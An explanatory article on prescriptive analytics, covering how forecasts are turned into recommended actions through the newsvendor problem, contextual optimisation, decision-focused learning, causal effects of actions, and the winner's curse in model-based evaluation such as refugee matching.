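# Prescriptive analytics and automated decision-making: when algorithms recommend actions instead of predictions

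## What separates a recommended action from a prediction

Prescriptive analytics uses data and mathematics to recommend an action. A prescriptive system starts with estimates of unknowns, such as next week's demand for a product or the risk that a delivery will fail. It then compares the actions open to an organisation and picks the one that scores best against a stated goal. Sometimes a person reads the recommendation and decides what to do, and sometimes software carries it out directly. Moesmann and Pedersen (2024), in *Data-Driven Prescriptive Analytics Applications*, report that many companies in retail, energy trading and other industries already work this way, though their staff may never have heard the term.

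Writers usually explain prescriptive analytics by comparing it with descriptive and predictive analytics. IBM did this in *The Analytics Journey* (2010), an article published by INFORMS, a professional society for operations research. Descriptive analytics uses data to show what has happened. Predictive analytics uses data to estimate what will or might happen. Prescriptive analytics computes which actions would best meet a set of objectives within given limits. The research firm Gartner (2015) adds a fourth type, "diagnostic" analytics, which looks for the reasons something happened.

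Suppose a shop orders 100 trays of sushi every evening, sells them the next day and throws away whatever remains at closing time. A descriptive report shows that it sold an average of 92 trays a day and sold out on about half of all days. The report is accurate, but 92 understates demand because the till doesn't record people who came in after the last tray had sold. A predictive model corrects for the sold-out days and estimates tomorrow's demand as a mean of 100 trays with a standard deviation of 20, so demand falls between 80 and 120 on about two days in three. A prescriptive system recommends an action, such as "order 117".

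### The parts of a prescriptive system

The number 117 does not appear in the forecast, so somebody has to supply more than a forecast to reach it. An analyst or a statistical model produces the forecast itself. The buyer and the supplier settle the possible actions, which here are the whole numbers of trays that the shop could order (the supplier may sell only in boxes of ten, say). The owner of the shop chooses the objective, which is the quantity that the system is to make as large or as small as possible. Expected profit is the obvious candidate, though not the only one. Constraints rule out some actions. The size of the refrigerator is one, food-safety law may be another, and a weekly budget is one that management imposes on itself. Finally, an analyst or a software company supplies the method for choosing an action. A formula is enough for one product, but a company that plans thousands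 of delivery routes needs a search algorithm.

*ML Prescriptive Canvas for Optimizing Business Outcomes* (Shteingart, Oostra and colleagues, 2022) turns much the same list into a worksheet for companies. The business names one figure to improve, which forces it to settle trade-offs between its goals. It also names an action it controls and any limit on that action, and data scientists then translate all this into something they can measure for each customer. In one example, the best plan for a team that tries to keep customers from leaving depends on how the company judges the team. If the measure is how many of the customers it contacts end up staying, the team does best by contacting customers who would have stayed anyway, but that plan would waste money if the aim were to reduce how many customers leave overall.

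Of all these parts, the forecast is the easiest to check. After a few weeks of sales, the shop will know whether an estimate of 100 trays was any good. But the owner can't learn from sales figures whether to care more about profit or about turning people away. This may be partly why data scientists spend so much effort on forecasts. Shteingart and colleagues searched the descriptions of 5,388 contests on Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions, and did not find the words "action", "policy" or "decision" once. A keyword count is a crude measure, and Shteingart and colleagues work for a software vendor with a commercial interest in prescriptive analytics, but the absence of all three words is still notable.

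### The stock problem with numbers

Suppose the shop sells each tray for 10, an unsold tray is worth nothing, and demand is normally distributed with the mean of 100 and standard deviation of 20 given above. The owner wants the highest expected profit. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one.

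The simplest way to solve it is to consider one extra tray at a time. The shop pays for the tray whether or not it sells, but receives 10 only if demand is high enough to sell it. So the shop should keep adding trays as long as 10 times the chance of selling the next one exceeds that tray's cost.

At a unit cost of 2, the shop should keep adding until the chance of selling the next tray has dropped to 20%. In a normal distribution that point lies 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, which gives 100 + 0.84 × 20, or about 117 trays. At a unit cost of 8, a tray is worth ordering only if it has at least an 80% chance of selling. That point lies 0.84 standard deviations below the mean, and the best order is about 83. In general, for a price p and a unit cost c, the best order Q satisfies

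P(demand ≤ Q) = (p − c) / p

The right-hand side, which contains all the costs, is 0.8 in the cheap case and 0.2 in the expensive one. The forecast appears only on the left-hand side.

Expected daily profit for four possible orders looks like this:

| Trays ordered | Unit cost 2 | Unit cost 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 83 | 642 | 144 |
| 100 | 720 | 120 |
| 117 | 744 | 42 |
| 133 | 730 | −68 |

Both columns use the same forecast. A better forecaster could narrow the standard deviation, but would still need to know what a tray costs to choose between ordering 83 and 117. Even ordering the mean is right only when a tray costs exactly 5.

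The right-hand column also shows how an optimised order can go wrong even when the forecast is perfect. If the supplier raises the price from 2 to 8 and nobody updates the system, it still recommends 117 trays, and the shop earns 42 a day. It would have earned 120 a day if the buyer had ignored the system and ordered the mean.

The last row uses a different objective. If the owner wants to run out on no more than one day in twenty, the shop needs to order roughly 133 trays. Meeting that target lowers expected profit by 14 a day when trays are cheap, which plenty of owners would accept to keep their regulars, but it turns a profitable product into a loss when trays are expensive. Constraints can have little effect on profit. If the refrigerator has room for only 110 trays, the shop with cheap trays orders 110 and expects a profit of about 740, less than 4 below the most it could expect with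 unlimited space.

### From a risk score to a recommendation

In the shop, the step from forecast to order depends on prices. Elsewhere, the same step involves losses that have no listed price. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes a recommendation as the result of a "normative mapping from predictions to actions". "Normative" means that the mapping includes a judgement about what is good or bad, or about which mistakes are worse. The same prediction can therefore lead to many different recommendations.

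Her case is bail in Kentucky. Judges there already had a computed prediction of whether a defendant would commit a new offence or miss a court date before trial. In June 2011 a new policy added a recommendation: do not require money for release if the predicted risk is low or moderate. The calculation of risk stayed as it was. Officials who worried more about missed court dates could have recommended release without money only for low-risk defendants, and officials who worried more about jailing people before trial could have extended it to some in the high-risk group. Each of these policies would have used identical scores. (Judges did change their decisions after the recommendation arrived, by more than Albright can put down to the scores.)

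Albright arranges the ways of combining people and algorithms into four settings, which carry over easily to the shop:

1. The person gets nothing from an algorithm. The buyer orders from experience.
2. The person gets a prediction. The buyer sees "100 trays, give or take 20" and works out the order alone.
3. The person gets a prediction and a recommendation. The buyer sees the forecast and "order 117", and may order something else.
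4. The algorithm's rule determines the outcome. The order for 117 goes to the supplier without passing the buyer's desk.

Much of the research on algorithms and human decisions, as Albright points out, compares settings that are far apart. Studies that find algorithms outperform people usually compare the first setting with the fourth. Studies of people who use algorithms at their own discretion usually compare the first with the second or third, and often don't distinguish between those two. If the buyer's orders change after the shop installs a forecast and a recommended order on the same day, nobody can tell whether the buyer learned something about demand or just followed the recommendation.

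### Prescriptive does not mean automated

Whether a system optimises and whether a person looks at each case are separate matters, and every combination exists. The four settings are therefore not a scale of mathematical sophistication on which the most sophisticated systems act alone.

A telephone company might have a model that estimates each customer's chance of leaving. A common rule, which Shteingart and colleagues describe, is to contact everyone whose score is above a threshold. Software can apply that rule to a million customers overnight without human review, but the rule doesn't compare actions. Because it doesn't estimate what a call would achieve, it selects people who will leave whatever the company does, and also people who leave because the call reminded them that they had meant to cancel. Choosing the threshold involved a value judgement, though someone may simply have picked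 a round number. It is just as common for software to compare actions but leave the decision to a person. A route planner can compare the fuel and time needed for millions of possible routes, then print the best one for a dispatcher who is free to reject it.

In 2010, predictive analytics was, if anything, the more automated of the two. IBM described predictive models that triggered immediate actions, such as flagging a suspicious transaction or opening a chat with a customer who seemed about to leave. According to *The Analytics Journey*, optimisation took too much computing to be used in high-volume transactions at the time. Basu (2013), whose company Ayata sold prescriptive software, still distinguished "prescriptive automation", such as Google's self-driving car, from ordinary prescriptive software, which needed people to carry out its advice.

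Trade usage has blurred the distinction between recommendation and prediction. River Logic's *Did Gartner Get Prescriptive Analytics Wrong?*, a blog post from a software vendor, quotes a Gartner definition under which the output of prescriptive analytics is a decision instead of an estimate, then complains that Gartner applies the term to both mathematical optimisation and the automatic execution of rules. A Gartner analyst used a similarly broad definition in a talk that destinationCRM (2017) reported, including both predefined frameworks for choosing between alternatives and the evaluation of options under constraints. River Logic has a commercial reason to object, but the complaint is fair. The broad definition gives the threshold on a customer's score and the route planner the same label, although only the route planner compares possible actions against an objective. The narrower definition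 is more useful because an auditor can use it to determine what to request, namely the objective, the constraints and the list of actions. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a US bill that Albright quotes, blurs the distinction in another way by using "automated decision-making system" even for software that merely "facilitates human decision making".

### Where the idea and the word came from

The idea is much older than the name. Operations research, which grew out of military planning in the Second World War, already sought the best action under limits. In *Decision Analysis*, Raiffa (2007) begins his memoir of that discipline, which studies how to choose under uncertainty, with the operations research of the late 1940s. Decision support systems later put data and models on managers' screens, but for a long time they could not handle the harder optimisation problems. IBM's 2010 article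 recalls that scheduling problems had once taken hours or days to solve, by which time the answer was of little use. Airlines face another optimisation problem in yield management, where they decide how many seats to hold back from early buyers of cheap tickets for travellers who may later pay the full fare. An airline should hold back one more seat as long as the full fare, multiplied by the chance of selling that seat at the full fare, exceeds the cheap fare. This is the same calculation as in the sushi example, with seats instead of trays. *Business Value in Integrating Predictive and Prescriptive Analytics Models* (2017), a teaching case, cites a 1989 paper that applies a probabilistic decision model to airline seats.

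The word "prescriptive" was used in decision research before software companies adopted it. Dyer and Smith (2021), in *Innovations in the Science and Practice of Decision Analysis*, trace it to a 1988 book by Bell and colleagues, who placed a prescriptive perspective beside the normative one (how an ideally rational person would choose) and the descriptive one (how people really choose). Smith and von Winterfeldt (2004), in *Decision Analysis in Management Science*, explain that prescriptive work in this sense uses normative models to help people make better decisions while allowing for the limits of human judgement. Around 2010, the word joined a new set of three terms, descriptive, predictive and prescriptive analytics, in which "descriptive" referred to sales reports and dashboards instead of psychology, and the three were treated as successive stages.

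Who first used the term "prescriptive analytics" is less clear than the literature suggests. Moesmann and Pedersen credit IBM, citing its article published by INFORMS on 5 December 2010. But INFORMS (2010) had already used the term on 3 October, in an account of a market study that the consulting firm Capgemini had finished for it on 16 June. *The Role of Machine Learning in Business Optimization* (Apte, 2010), a conference paper by an IBM researcher, also uses it. IBM may still have coined the term, because the steering committee for the Capgemini study included Irv Lustig, whom INFORMS's *The Analytics Movement* lists as an author of IBM's article. Either group could have taken the term from the other, or both could have taken it from somebody else.

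The organisations promoting these terms stood to gain from them. IBM's article matched predictive analytics to its SPSS software and prescriptive analytics to its ILOG software. Bloor's *It’s not just Analytics…* (2010), a note by an industry analyst, remarked that IBM's advice to add optimisation as the next stage fitted its purchase of ILOG. INFORMS had shrunk from nearly 15,000 members in 1994 to about 10,000 and was looking for a way into a growing market. ISG Research (2015) said the industry was turning to predictive and prescriptive products because the market for reporting software was saturated. The term "predictive analytics" may also have had a commercial origin. Piatetsky's *Birthdate of “Predictive Analytics” term* (2013) repeats a claim that SPSS introduced it in January 2003 to set itself apart from sellers of reporting tools, but adds that similar terms were already in use.

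Stryker's *What is prescriptive analytics?*, still on IBM's website, calls prescriptive analytics "the most advanced" kind. This ranking is harmless as a description of the order in which a company might buy software, but it has little support as a claim about quality, since a recommendation inherits every error in the forecast and adds the risk of a wrong cost or a badly chosen objective. Not everyone in the trade accepted the ranking. Gartner itself advised companies to use all the types together. Forrester (2017), a rival research firm, said it was wrong to define prescriptive analytics as whatever comes after predictive analytics, and preferred to use the term for anything that improves decisions. A sceptical writer in *Machine Learning Times* looked for cases in which prescriptive analytics needed techniques that predictive modellers did not already have, and found several, all of which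 took their methods from operations research.

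## How a prediction is turned into a decision

The sushi shop could turn its forecast into an order with one formula because the forecast was the same every day. Most organisations know something about each case they decide. By closing time the buyer knows whether tomorrow is a Monday and whether rain is likely, and a wet Monday probably calls for fewer trays than a sunny Saturday.

Bertsimas and Kallus (2014), in *From Predictive to Prescriptive Analytics*, put this kind of problem into a general form. Let X stand for whatever the decision-maker can observe beforehand (the weekday, the weather), Y for the unknown (tomorrow's demand), z for the action (the order) and c(z; Y) for the cost of having taken action z when the unknown turns out to be Y. The problem is to choose the allowed action z that minimises

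E[c(z; Y) | X = x]

E is the average over all possible values of Y. The part after the bar restricts that average to cases where X equals x, as it does today. A shop that wants to maximize profit can treat profit as a negative cost.

If an organisation knew exactly how the outcome Y depends on the circumstances X, it could use an optimisation routine to find the best decision. In practice it has only a record of the circumstances and outcomes of past cases, and the methods below differ in how they use that record.

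### Why a point forecast falls short

A point forecast predicts Y as a single number. Even when the forecast is as accurate as possible, the action that would be cheapest if it came exactly true may not be the best one. The shop would order 100 trays whether a tray costs 2 or 8, although the best orders were about 117 and 83, respectively.

More data does not solve this problem. With unlimited records, the forecast would match the true average for days like tomorrow, but demand would still vary around that average, and ordering too many trays would still cost a different amount from ordering too few. Allowing for the margin of error in the estimated average does not help either because, as Bertsimas and Kallus point out, that margin shrinks to nothing as data accumulates, while demand keeps varying as much as before.

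A simulation showed the effect for a company with five warehouses and twelve delivery locations, which could make its goods early and cheaply or at the last minute for more money. Decisions based on a point forecast, which leaves out the remaining uncertainty, soon stopped improving as the records grew, and their cost stayed above the lowest achievable. The same happened with sample average approximation, a standard method that picks the one action with the lowest average cost over all past outcomes. This method ignores X, so it treats a wet Monday like any other day. With fewer than about 64 past cases, however, it did as well as or better than the alternatives.

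A point forecast is sometimes enough to make a decision. If the cost is proportional to the unknown quantity, the average cost depends only on that quantity's average, as Sadana, Chenreddy and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Contextual Optimization Methods for Decision-Making under Uncertainty*. A driver who wants the shortest expected journey needs only the expected time on each road. The shop also needs only one number, but it is a percentile of demand (the 80th when trays cost 2) rather than the mean.

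A point forecast can lead to the best decision only in a limited range of problems. In *Decision-Focused Learning*, a tutorial for researchers, Liu (2026) describes counterexamples with several products in which no point forecast of demand leads to the best order. Liu also warns about unknowns that appear in the constraints. A van with just enough room for an average day's parcels will be too small on roughly half of all days, so a plan that looks feasible under the forecast may often be impossible to carry out.

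### Choosing an action from similar past cases

Bertsimas and Kallus propose to do without the single number. Their method keeps the outcomes of past cases, gives each case a weight according to how closely it resembles today's, and searches for the action with the lowest weighted cost:

choose z to minimise w₁(x)·c(z; y₁) + w₂(x)·c(z; y₂) + … + w_N(x)·c(z; y_N)

Here y₁ to y_N are the N past outcomes, and w₁(x) is the weight of the first case when today's circumstances are x.

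The simplest weights come from nearest neighbours. The analyst picks a number k, then gives the k most similar past cases a weight of 1/k each and all others zero. Suppose tomorrow is a wet Monday, and on the six most similar days in the shop's records customers wanted 60, 70, 75, 80, 90 and 105 trays. At a unit cost of 2, the next tray is again worth ordering only if it has more than a 20% chance of selling. Customers would have bought an 81st tray on two of the six days, or 33%, so the shop should order more than 80. They would have bought a 91st on only one day, or 17%, so the best order is 90. At a unit cost of 8, the best order is 70. A point forecast would give the mean of the six days, 80, in both cases.

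A decision tree instead defines similarity by sorting past cases into groups through a series of yes-or-no splits, such as wet or dry and weekday or weekend. Every case in today's group gets the same weight. Since all the days in a group share one best order, an analyst can work out the orders in advance and print them on the tree for the staff to look up. A random forest averages the weights from a collection of such trees, each grown from a random part of the data. A past day therefore generally counts for more if many of the trees put it in the same group as today.

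For nearest neighbours, Bertsimas and Kallus prove that the expected cost approaches the lowest achievable by observing X, provided that k grows with the amount of data but more slowly, and that the cost function is reasonably well behaved. They have no such proof for trees and forests, but in simulations these methods also came close to the best achievable cost. Adding irrelevant variables to the data made some of the other methods perform worse but hardly affected trees and forests.

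### How far towards perfect foresight

A fall in cost is hard to interpret without knowing how far costs could have fallen. Bertsimas and Kallus therefore define a coefficient of prescriptiveness, P, which compares a method's cost with the cost of the best single decision based on past outcomes without X, and with the cost if the decision-maker had known Y in advance.

P = 1 − (cost of the method − cost with perfect foresight) / (cost of the baseline − cost with perfect foresight)

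Perfect foresight scores 1 and the baseline scores 0. A method that does worse than the baseline scores below zero. On the six wet Mondays, with trays at a unit cost of 2 and the shop's everyday order of 117 as the baseline, the figures are:

| How the shop orders | Trays | Average daily profit | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same order every day | 117 | 566 | 0 |
| Point forecast | 80 | 582 | 0.21 |
| Weighted past cases | 90 | 595 | 0.39 |
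| Perfect foresight | as demanded | 640 | 1 |

The table overstates how well the order of 90 performs, because the same six days were used to choose the order and to evaluate it. Bertsimas and Kallus calculate P on cases that were not used to fit the method.

Even the best possible use of X can leave P well below 1. In the simulated company, P levelled off at 0.46 for the methods that reached the lowest achievable cost. The variables in X explained only about 16% of the variation in demand, which most forecasters would consider poor, but using them closed nearly half of the gap in cost.

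The largest test in the paper used records from the distribution arm of an international media company, which shipped about 1 billion units a year to some 50,000 shops. The distributor chooses the stock for each shop and owns it until a customer buys it. Making another disc costs little, so the distributor's main aim is to sell as many as possible from limited shelf space. Each week it has to divide each shop's space among titles, and new releases are the hardest to allocate because they have no sales history.

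Bertsimas and Kallus restricted the study to video titles in Europe. They combined four years of the distributor's records with film data from IMDb and Rotten Tomatoes and the regional volume of Google searches for each title. These sources produced 91 variables, from which they grew forests of 500 trees. The number of people who had rated a film was a much better guide to its sales than the rating itself. As in the sushi shop, the records showed sales instead of demand, so they also adjusted the weights to allow for weeks in which a title had sold out.

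P averaged 0.88 over just under 20,000 locations, which means the method closed 88% of the gap between the baseline and perfect foresight. At the four locations with separately reported figures, the method scored between 0.85 and 0.90, while orders derived from a point forecast scored between 0.40 and 0.57. Bertsimas and Kallus had strengthened the baseline by letting it account for how long each title had been on sale.

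The 88% is a share of a gap, not an 88% increase in sales, and it doesn't show how wide the gap was. It also comes from a test on past data, during which no shop stocked its shelves this way. For each of 150 weeks between December 2011 and November 2014, Bertsimas and Kallus gave the method only the data available before that week, calculated an order and compared it with what customers then bought. To score the orders fairly when some titles had sold out, they had to assume that every shop had a quarter of its real shelf space. Choosing the right titles matters most when space is scarce, so the figure might be different for shelves of the real size.

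### Training a forecast on the decisions it leads to

The distributor's random forests were trained to predict sales, and the limits on shelf space were applied only afterwards. Researchers call this two-step approach "predict-then-optimise". Its weakness is that the forecasting model is trained to minimise average error, even though some errors are expensive and others cost nothing.

Take a driver who can choose between two routes. Route A really takes 30 minutes and route B takes 32.

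| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Sum of squared errors | Route chosen | Minutes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 32 | 9 | B | 2 |
| 40 | 45 | 269 | A | 0 |

The forecast in the top row is nearly right but puts the driver on the slower route. The one below it is far off for both routes but ranks them correctly. *PolyStepOR* (2026), a paper on training methods, makes the general point that a large error may leave a decision unchanged, while a small error near the boundary between two decisions can lead to a much worse one.

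Decision-focused learning trains the forecasting model on the cost of the decisions that its forecasts lead to. The idea goes back at least to a 1997 paper by Bengio, who trained a neural network to do well on a financial task instead of minimising its prediction error. Elmachtoub and Grigas later supplied what has become the usual measure of that cost, a regret loss that Liu writes as

regret = c·w*(ĉ) − c·w*(c)

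In this formula, c is the list of true costs, ĉ is the forecast of them, and w*(ĉ) is the decision that would be best if the forecast were right. The first term is therefore the true cost of the chosen decision, and the last term is the true cost of the best decision. For the driver, regret is 32 − 30 = 2 minutes with the forecast of 33 and 32, and zero with the forecast of 40 and 45.

Regret is hard to use as a training loss. A model normally learns through many small adjustments, each in the direction that reduces the loss. But if the forecast for route A falls from 33 to 32.5 minutes, the driver still takes route B and regret stays at 2. It drops to zero only when the forecast for A falls below the forecast for B. Because the loss is flat nearly everywhere, with sudden jumps, most small adjustments don't reveal which direction would reduce it. Elmachtoub and Grigas addressed this by training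 on a smoother substitute, and many other substitutes have followed.

The amount of computing is another obstacle. To measure how good a decision a forecast leads to, the training program has to solve the optimisation problem, and it may have to repeat this for every past case at every training step. *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) identifies these repeated solutions as the core bottleneck. Choosing between two routes takes almost no time, but a delivery company may need hours to solve its problem even once.

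Training on regret can also make the forecast unusable for any other purpose. Multiplying both travel times by ten doesn't change the choice of route, so a forecast of 400 and 450 minutes has the same regret as one of 40 and 45. A customer couldn't rely on either forecast to know when the parcel would arrive.

Some methods skip the forecast and learn a decision rule that goes straight from X to an action. Sadana and colleagues treat these methods as a separate family. The rule is quick to use once trained, but Kolcu and Murat (2021) point out in *Integrated Optimization of Predictive and Prescriptive Tasks* that it may recommend actions that violate constraints.

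### When decision-focused training helps

In theory, whether decision-focused training helps depends mostly on whether the forecasting model can match reality. Statisticians call a model misspecified if no setting of its parameters does so, as when an analyst fits a straight line to a curved relationship. Such a model must make errors somewhere, and decision-focused training shifts them to where they do little harm.

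Liu gives the example of two roads, one with a fixed cost of 1 and the other with a cost that depends on a weather variable x. The best choice switches from one road to the other at about x = 1. The fit with the smallest squared error follows the data closely overall but puts the switch at x = 4, so everyone who travels when x is between 1 and 4 takes the wrong road. Another fit predicts costs much less accurately but puts the switch in the right place. Liu adds that, for the same reason, observations near the switch are more useful to collect than those far from it, where the right choice is already obvious.

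If the model can match reality, accurate predictions and good decisions don't conflict, and the two-step method has the advantage because it learns from the full travel time on every past journey. Decision-focused training learns from regret, which reduces much of that information to which route would have been faster and by how much, so it tends to need more data to perform as well.

*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023) proves that, for very large samples, the two-step method does best and sample average approximation does worst when the model is correct, and that the order reverses when the model is misspecified. This result is hard to apply because even the tiniest misspecification reverses the order, and every real model is at least slightly wrong. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025) therefore studied finite samples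 and degrees of error in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*. They found that decision-focused training makes large regrets rarer when the model is substantially wrong, but that the two-step method can be better at avoiding very large regrets when the model is nearly right. Analysts seldom know which case applies, so it is probably best to train both ways and compare how well the resulting decisions perform on data held back from training.

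Experiments on benchmark problems support this fairly well. *The intersection of machine learning with forecasting and optimisation* (Abolghasemi, 2022) reviews a study by Wilder and others that covered matching, budget allocation and recommendation problems. The decision-focused models made significantly better decisions, even though the two-step models often forecast more accurately. The review also describes a less encouraging comparison by Demirović and others on the knapsack problem, where the aim is to pack the most valuable set of items into a limited space. Taking the optimisation into account during training helped little on artificial data and perhaps somewhat more on noisy energy prices. Demirović and others thought the two-step method might suit difficult optimisation problems better.

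Another risk is overfitting, in which the model learns noise in the past data that will not recur. *Hidden Representation Clustering with Multi-Task Representation Learning towards Robust Online Budget Allocation* (2025) warns that decision-focused training makes this more likely. A related problem is the winner's curse, in which the option that looks best on noisy estimates tends to disappoint. Several methods try to limit overfitting by also training the model to predict accurately. Kolcu and Murat minimise a weighted average of prediction error and decision cost, and *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) uses both to set the direction of each training step.

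Field evidence is scarce, which makes a trial in India valuable. ARMMAN, a non-profit organisation, sends automated voice messages with health advice to pregnant women and new mothers. Many stop listening after a while. Health workers can phone to encourage them, but there are far more mothers than they can call. In *Decisions and Deployment*, Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) describe software that chooses whom to call. A model predicts how likely each mother is to listen next week with and without a call, given whether she is listening now. The software then ranks the mothers by the long-term benefit of a call.

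The trial randomly divided 9,000 mothers into three equal groups. One group received no calls. In each of the other two, health workers called 300 mothers a week for six weeks, using a list from a two-step model in one group and from a decision-focused model in the other. The group without calls lost 1,765 weeks of listening compared with its starting level. The two-step model reduced this loss by 10%, and the decision-focused model by 31%.

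That is a large difference, but it comes from a single trial, and the two-step method's results have varied about as much. In an earlier pilot with 23,003 mothers, the two-step method cut the loss by 32%. The mothers or the model may have differed between the pilot and the trial. The trial is a good reason to try decision-focused training in similar programmes, but it is weak evidence that doing so would triple the benefit.

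### When the action changes the outcome

The number of trays on the sushi shop's shelf presumably does not affect how many people want sushi, but a telephone call to a mother is meant to change what she does. A shop that raises its price should likewise expect fewer customers, so a forecast of demand at the old price is of little use for choosing a new one.

Bertsimas and Kallus write the outcome in such cases as Y(z), meaning the value that the unknown would take if the decision-maker chose action z. The problem becomes to choose z to minimise

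E[c(z; Y(z)) | X = x]

Choosing the best action is much harder when the action affects the outcome, because each past case shows what happened under only one action. If a shop charged 10 on a certain Monday and sold 80 trays, its records contain Y(10), the sales at that price, but not Y(12), the sales it would have made that day at a price of 12. Y(12) is a counterfactual outcome. Bertsimas and Kallus note that very different sets of counterfactual outcomes can fit the same records equally well and lead to different best actions. More records of the same kind can't determine which set is correct.

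Suppose the shop has always charged 10 on ordinary days, when it sells about 100 trays, and 12 during the town festival, when it sells about 130. A model that learns from price and sales alone will find that higher prices go with higher sales, and an optimiser that uses it will recommend charging 12 all year. But the festival caused both the higher price and the higher demand. The model can still predict that the shop sold a lot on a day when it charged 12, but the shop can't rely on it to set prices, because that requires knowing the causal effect of price on demand.

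Bertsimas and Kallus deal with the missing outcomes by assuming what statisticians call ignorability: among cases with the same X, the past choice of action was unrelated to how demand would have responded. This holds if the shop set past prices at random. Otherwise, X has to include everything that influenced both the earlier decisions and the demand. The method then extends the earlier one slightly, by treating price as one more feature in the search for similar cases. It estimates demand at a price of 12 on a wet Monday from past wet Mondays when the shop charged about 12.

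They consider the assumption particularly defensible for business decisions, arguing that managers can act only on what they can observe and that a company can record all of it. This seems optimistic. A manager may raise a price after talking to a hotel owner who is expecting three coaches, and no database will contain that conversation. Recording the festival wouldn't fully solve the sushi shop's problem either. Its records would still contain no ordinary day with a price of 12 and no festival day with a price of 10, so there would be no similar cases to learn from. The shop would have to vary its prices deliberately for a while and accept that some would turn out badly.

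Ignoring the effect of price on demand can be worse than accounting for it imperfectly. In a version of the simulated company that also set its own price, sample average approximation treated demand as fixed. It therefore raised the price without limit, which drove away all the customers and left no profit. The weighted methods, which took past prices into account, approached the best achievable profit as the amount of data grew.

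### Writing the problem down

All of these methods start from a cost function and a list of constraints, which specialists in operations research used to write. A language model can now draft both from a plain description, along with the code that passes them to an optimisation program, so people with no training in the subject can pose such problems themselves.

An optimisation program solves the problem as given, even if the draft leaves something out. If the draft omits the cost of unsold trays, the program will fill the refrigerator every night, and the owner will probably notice within a week. A missing constraint can be harder to spot. For example, the owner might say that the refrigerator holds 110 trays, but the draft omits this limit and the program recommends 117. That number looks sensible until the delivery arrives. If the draft omits a weekly budget instead, the mistake won't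 be visible in the shop, and the owner may find out only from the bank statement. A simple check is to set the limit very low, say 20 trays for the refrigerator, and run the program again. If it still recommends 117, the constraint is missing.

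## Why an optimised recommendation can disappoint

An optimisation program can solve its stated problem exactly and still recommend an action that does worse than predicted. The program picks the action with the highest estimated value, and that estimate is often too high. The objective may also measure something other than what people want, and acting on a prediction can change the data that people later use to check it.

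### The best-looking option

Suppose a company compares ten advertising plans. Each would earn 100, but the company has only estimates with a standard error of 10, so about two-thirds of the estimates fall between 90 and 110. If it picks the plan with the highest estimate, that estimate will be about 115 on average, but the plan will earn 100. With a hundred equally good plans, the highest estimate averages about 125, and the plan still earns 100.

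Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the company picks the plan with the highest estimate, which is almost always too high. Collecting more data reduces this effect, known as the winner's curse. Four times as many observations halve the standard error, and the highest of the ten estimates is then about 108.

Picking the plan with the highest estimate can still be sensible. If the plans' true values differ, with a standard deviation of 10 around a mean of 100, the best-looking of ten has an estimate of about 122 and earns about 111. That is better than the 100 expected from a random choice, but only half the estimated gain. A company that paid 15 for the analysis would expect a net gain but lose money.

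Optimisers usually choose among far more than a hundred options. If the towns have no limits on space, a program that assigns 1,000 people to 43 towns has 43 to the power of 1,000 possible plans. Companies that buy on estimated values, as Zillow did with houses, also risk the optimiser's curse.

### Judging a decision rule by its own model

The advertiser at least finds out what the chosen plan earned. A new decision rule is often harder to judge on past cases, because no one observed what would have happened under a different decision. The media distributor could compare any order with later sales, but a resettlement agency can't know whether a refugee who went to one city would have found work in another.

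A common way to evaluate recommended actions is to train a model on past cases, use it to choose an action for each case, and then add up the outcomes it predicts for those actions. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, call this model-based evaluation. They searched ten years of *Management Science*, a leading journal in the field, and found 55 papers that estimated a model from data, optimised a decision with it and reported an improvement. All but two relied on model-based evaluation, and 35 used the same model to choose the actions and to evaluate them. Only nine gave a confidence interval for the improvement, and none of those intervals accounted for the optimisation. The survey covers only one journal, and it may have missed some papers because a language model did the first screening of 875 abstracts.

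To find out how misleading it can be, Bastani and colleagues studied refugee matching. Resettlement agencies in the United States assign refugees with no ties in the country to one of several dozen locations, and record whether they have a job after 90 days. In 2018, researchers proposed predicting each refugee's chance of having a job in every location, then choosing the assignment with the highest predicted total employment. Published estimates of the improvement in employment range from 22% to 75%. Several countries have since used such matching to place thousands of refugees.

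Bastani and colleagues built an artificial version of the refugee placement problem in which matching could not help. Each refugee's chance of finding a job was the average of one figure for the person and one for the location. Some people were more employable than others and some places had more work, but nobody was especially suited to any one place. With every location full, swapping two people could change who was likely to find a job but not how many people were expected to find one.

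Bastani and colleagues trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees, used them to assign another 1,000, and repeated the assignment 250 times. The estimated gain from the method closest to the 2018 proposal was about 60%, although the true gain was zero. Two other types of model also produced estimates of a gain, though smaller ones. The researchers warn against preferring those two types, because both did worse under other simulation settings.

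### Why the usual safeguards fail

Bastani and colleagues show with two small examples that the defences researchers give for model-based evaluation are not enough. Researchers often show that the model predicts new cases accurately. Some add that past assignments were random, that the model is flexible enough to capture the truth, or that they used a second model, trained on separate data, to judge the decisions.

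In one example, a crop's yield rises in proportion to the fertiliser dose until it reaches 100 at 99% of the maximum dose, then collapses to zero at the full dose. A farmer tries doses at random and fits a straight line that starts at zero. The line's typical error is only about 6, because nearly all the doses lie on the rising part. But an optimiser that relies on the line recommends the full dose, where the predicted yield is 99.5 and the actual yield is zero. A second line fitted to fresh data would come out the same, so it would not reveal the mistake.

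A richer model could capture the collapse, but it would need regularisation to avoid fitting noise. Regularisation holds estimates near zero, or near an average, unless the data strongly support something else. The other example has two towns, A and B, and a single measure of skill that improves a refugee's prospects equally in both. Nearly all past refugees went to B, so the records show that skill helps but include too few people in A to show whether it helps there too.

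A regularised model attributes half the effect to skill in general and half to skill in B, so it wrongly predicts that a lack of skill does less harm in A than in B. The optimiser then sends everyone with below-average skill to A. If each standard deviation of skill is worth 10 points on some scale of job prospects, the model predicts an average gain of about 2 points per refugee, while the true gain is zero. A second model trained on different refugees would split the effect in the same way, so using it to check the first would appear to confirm the false gain.

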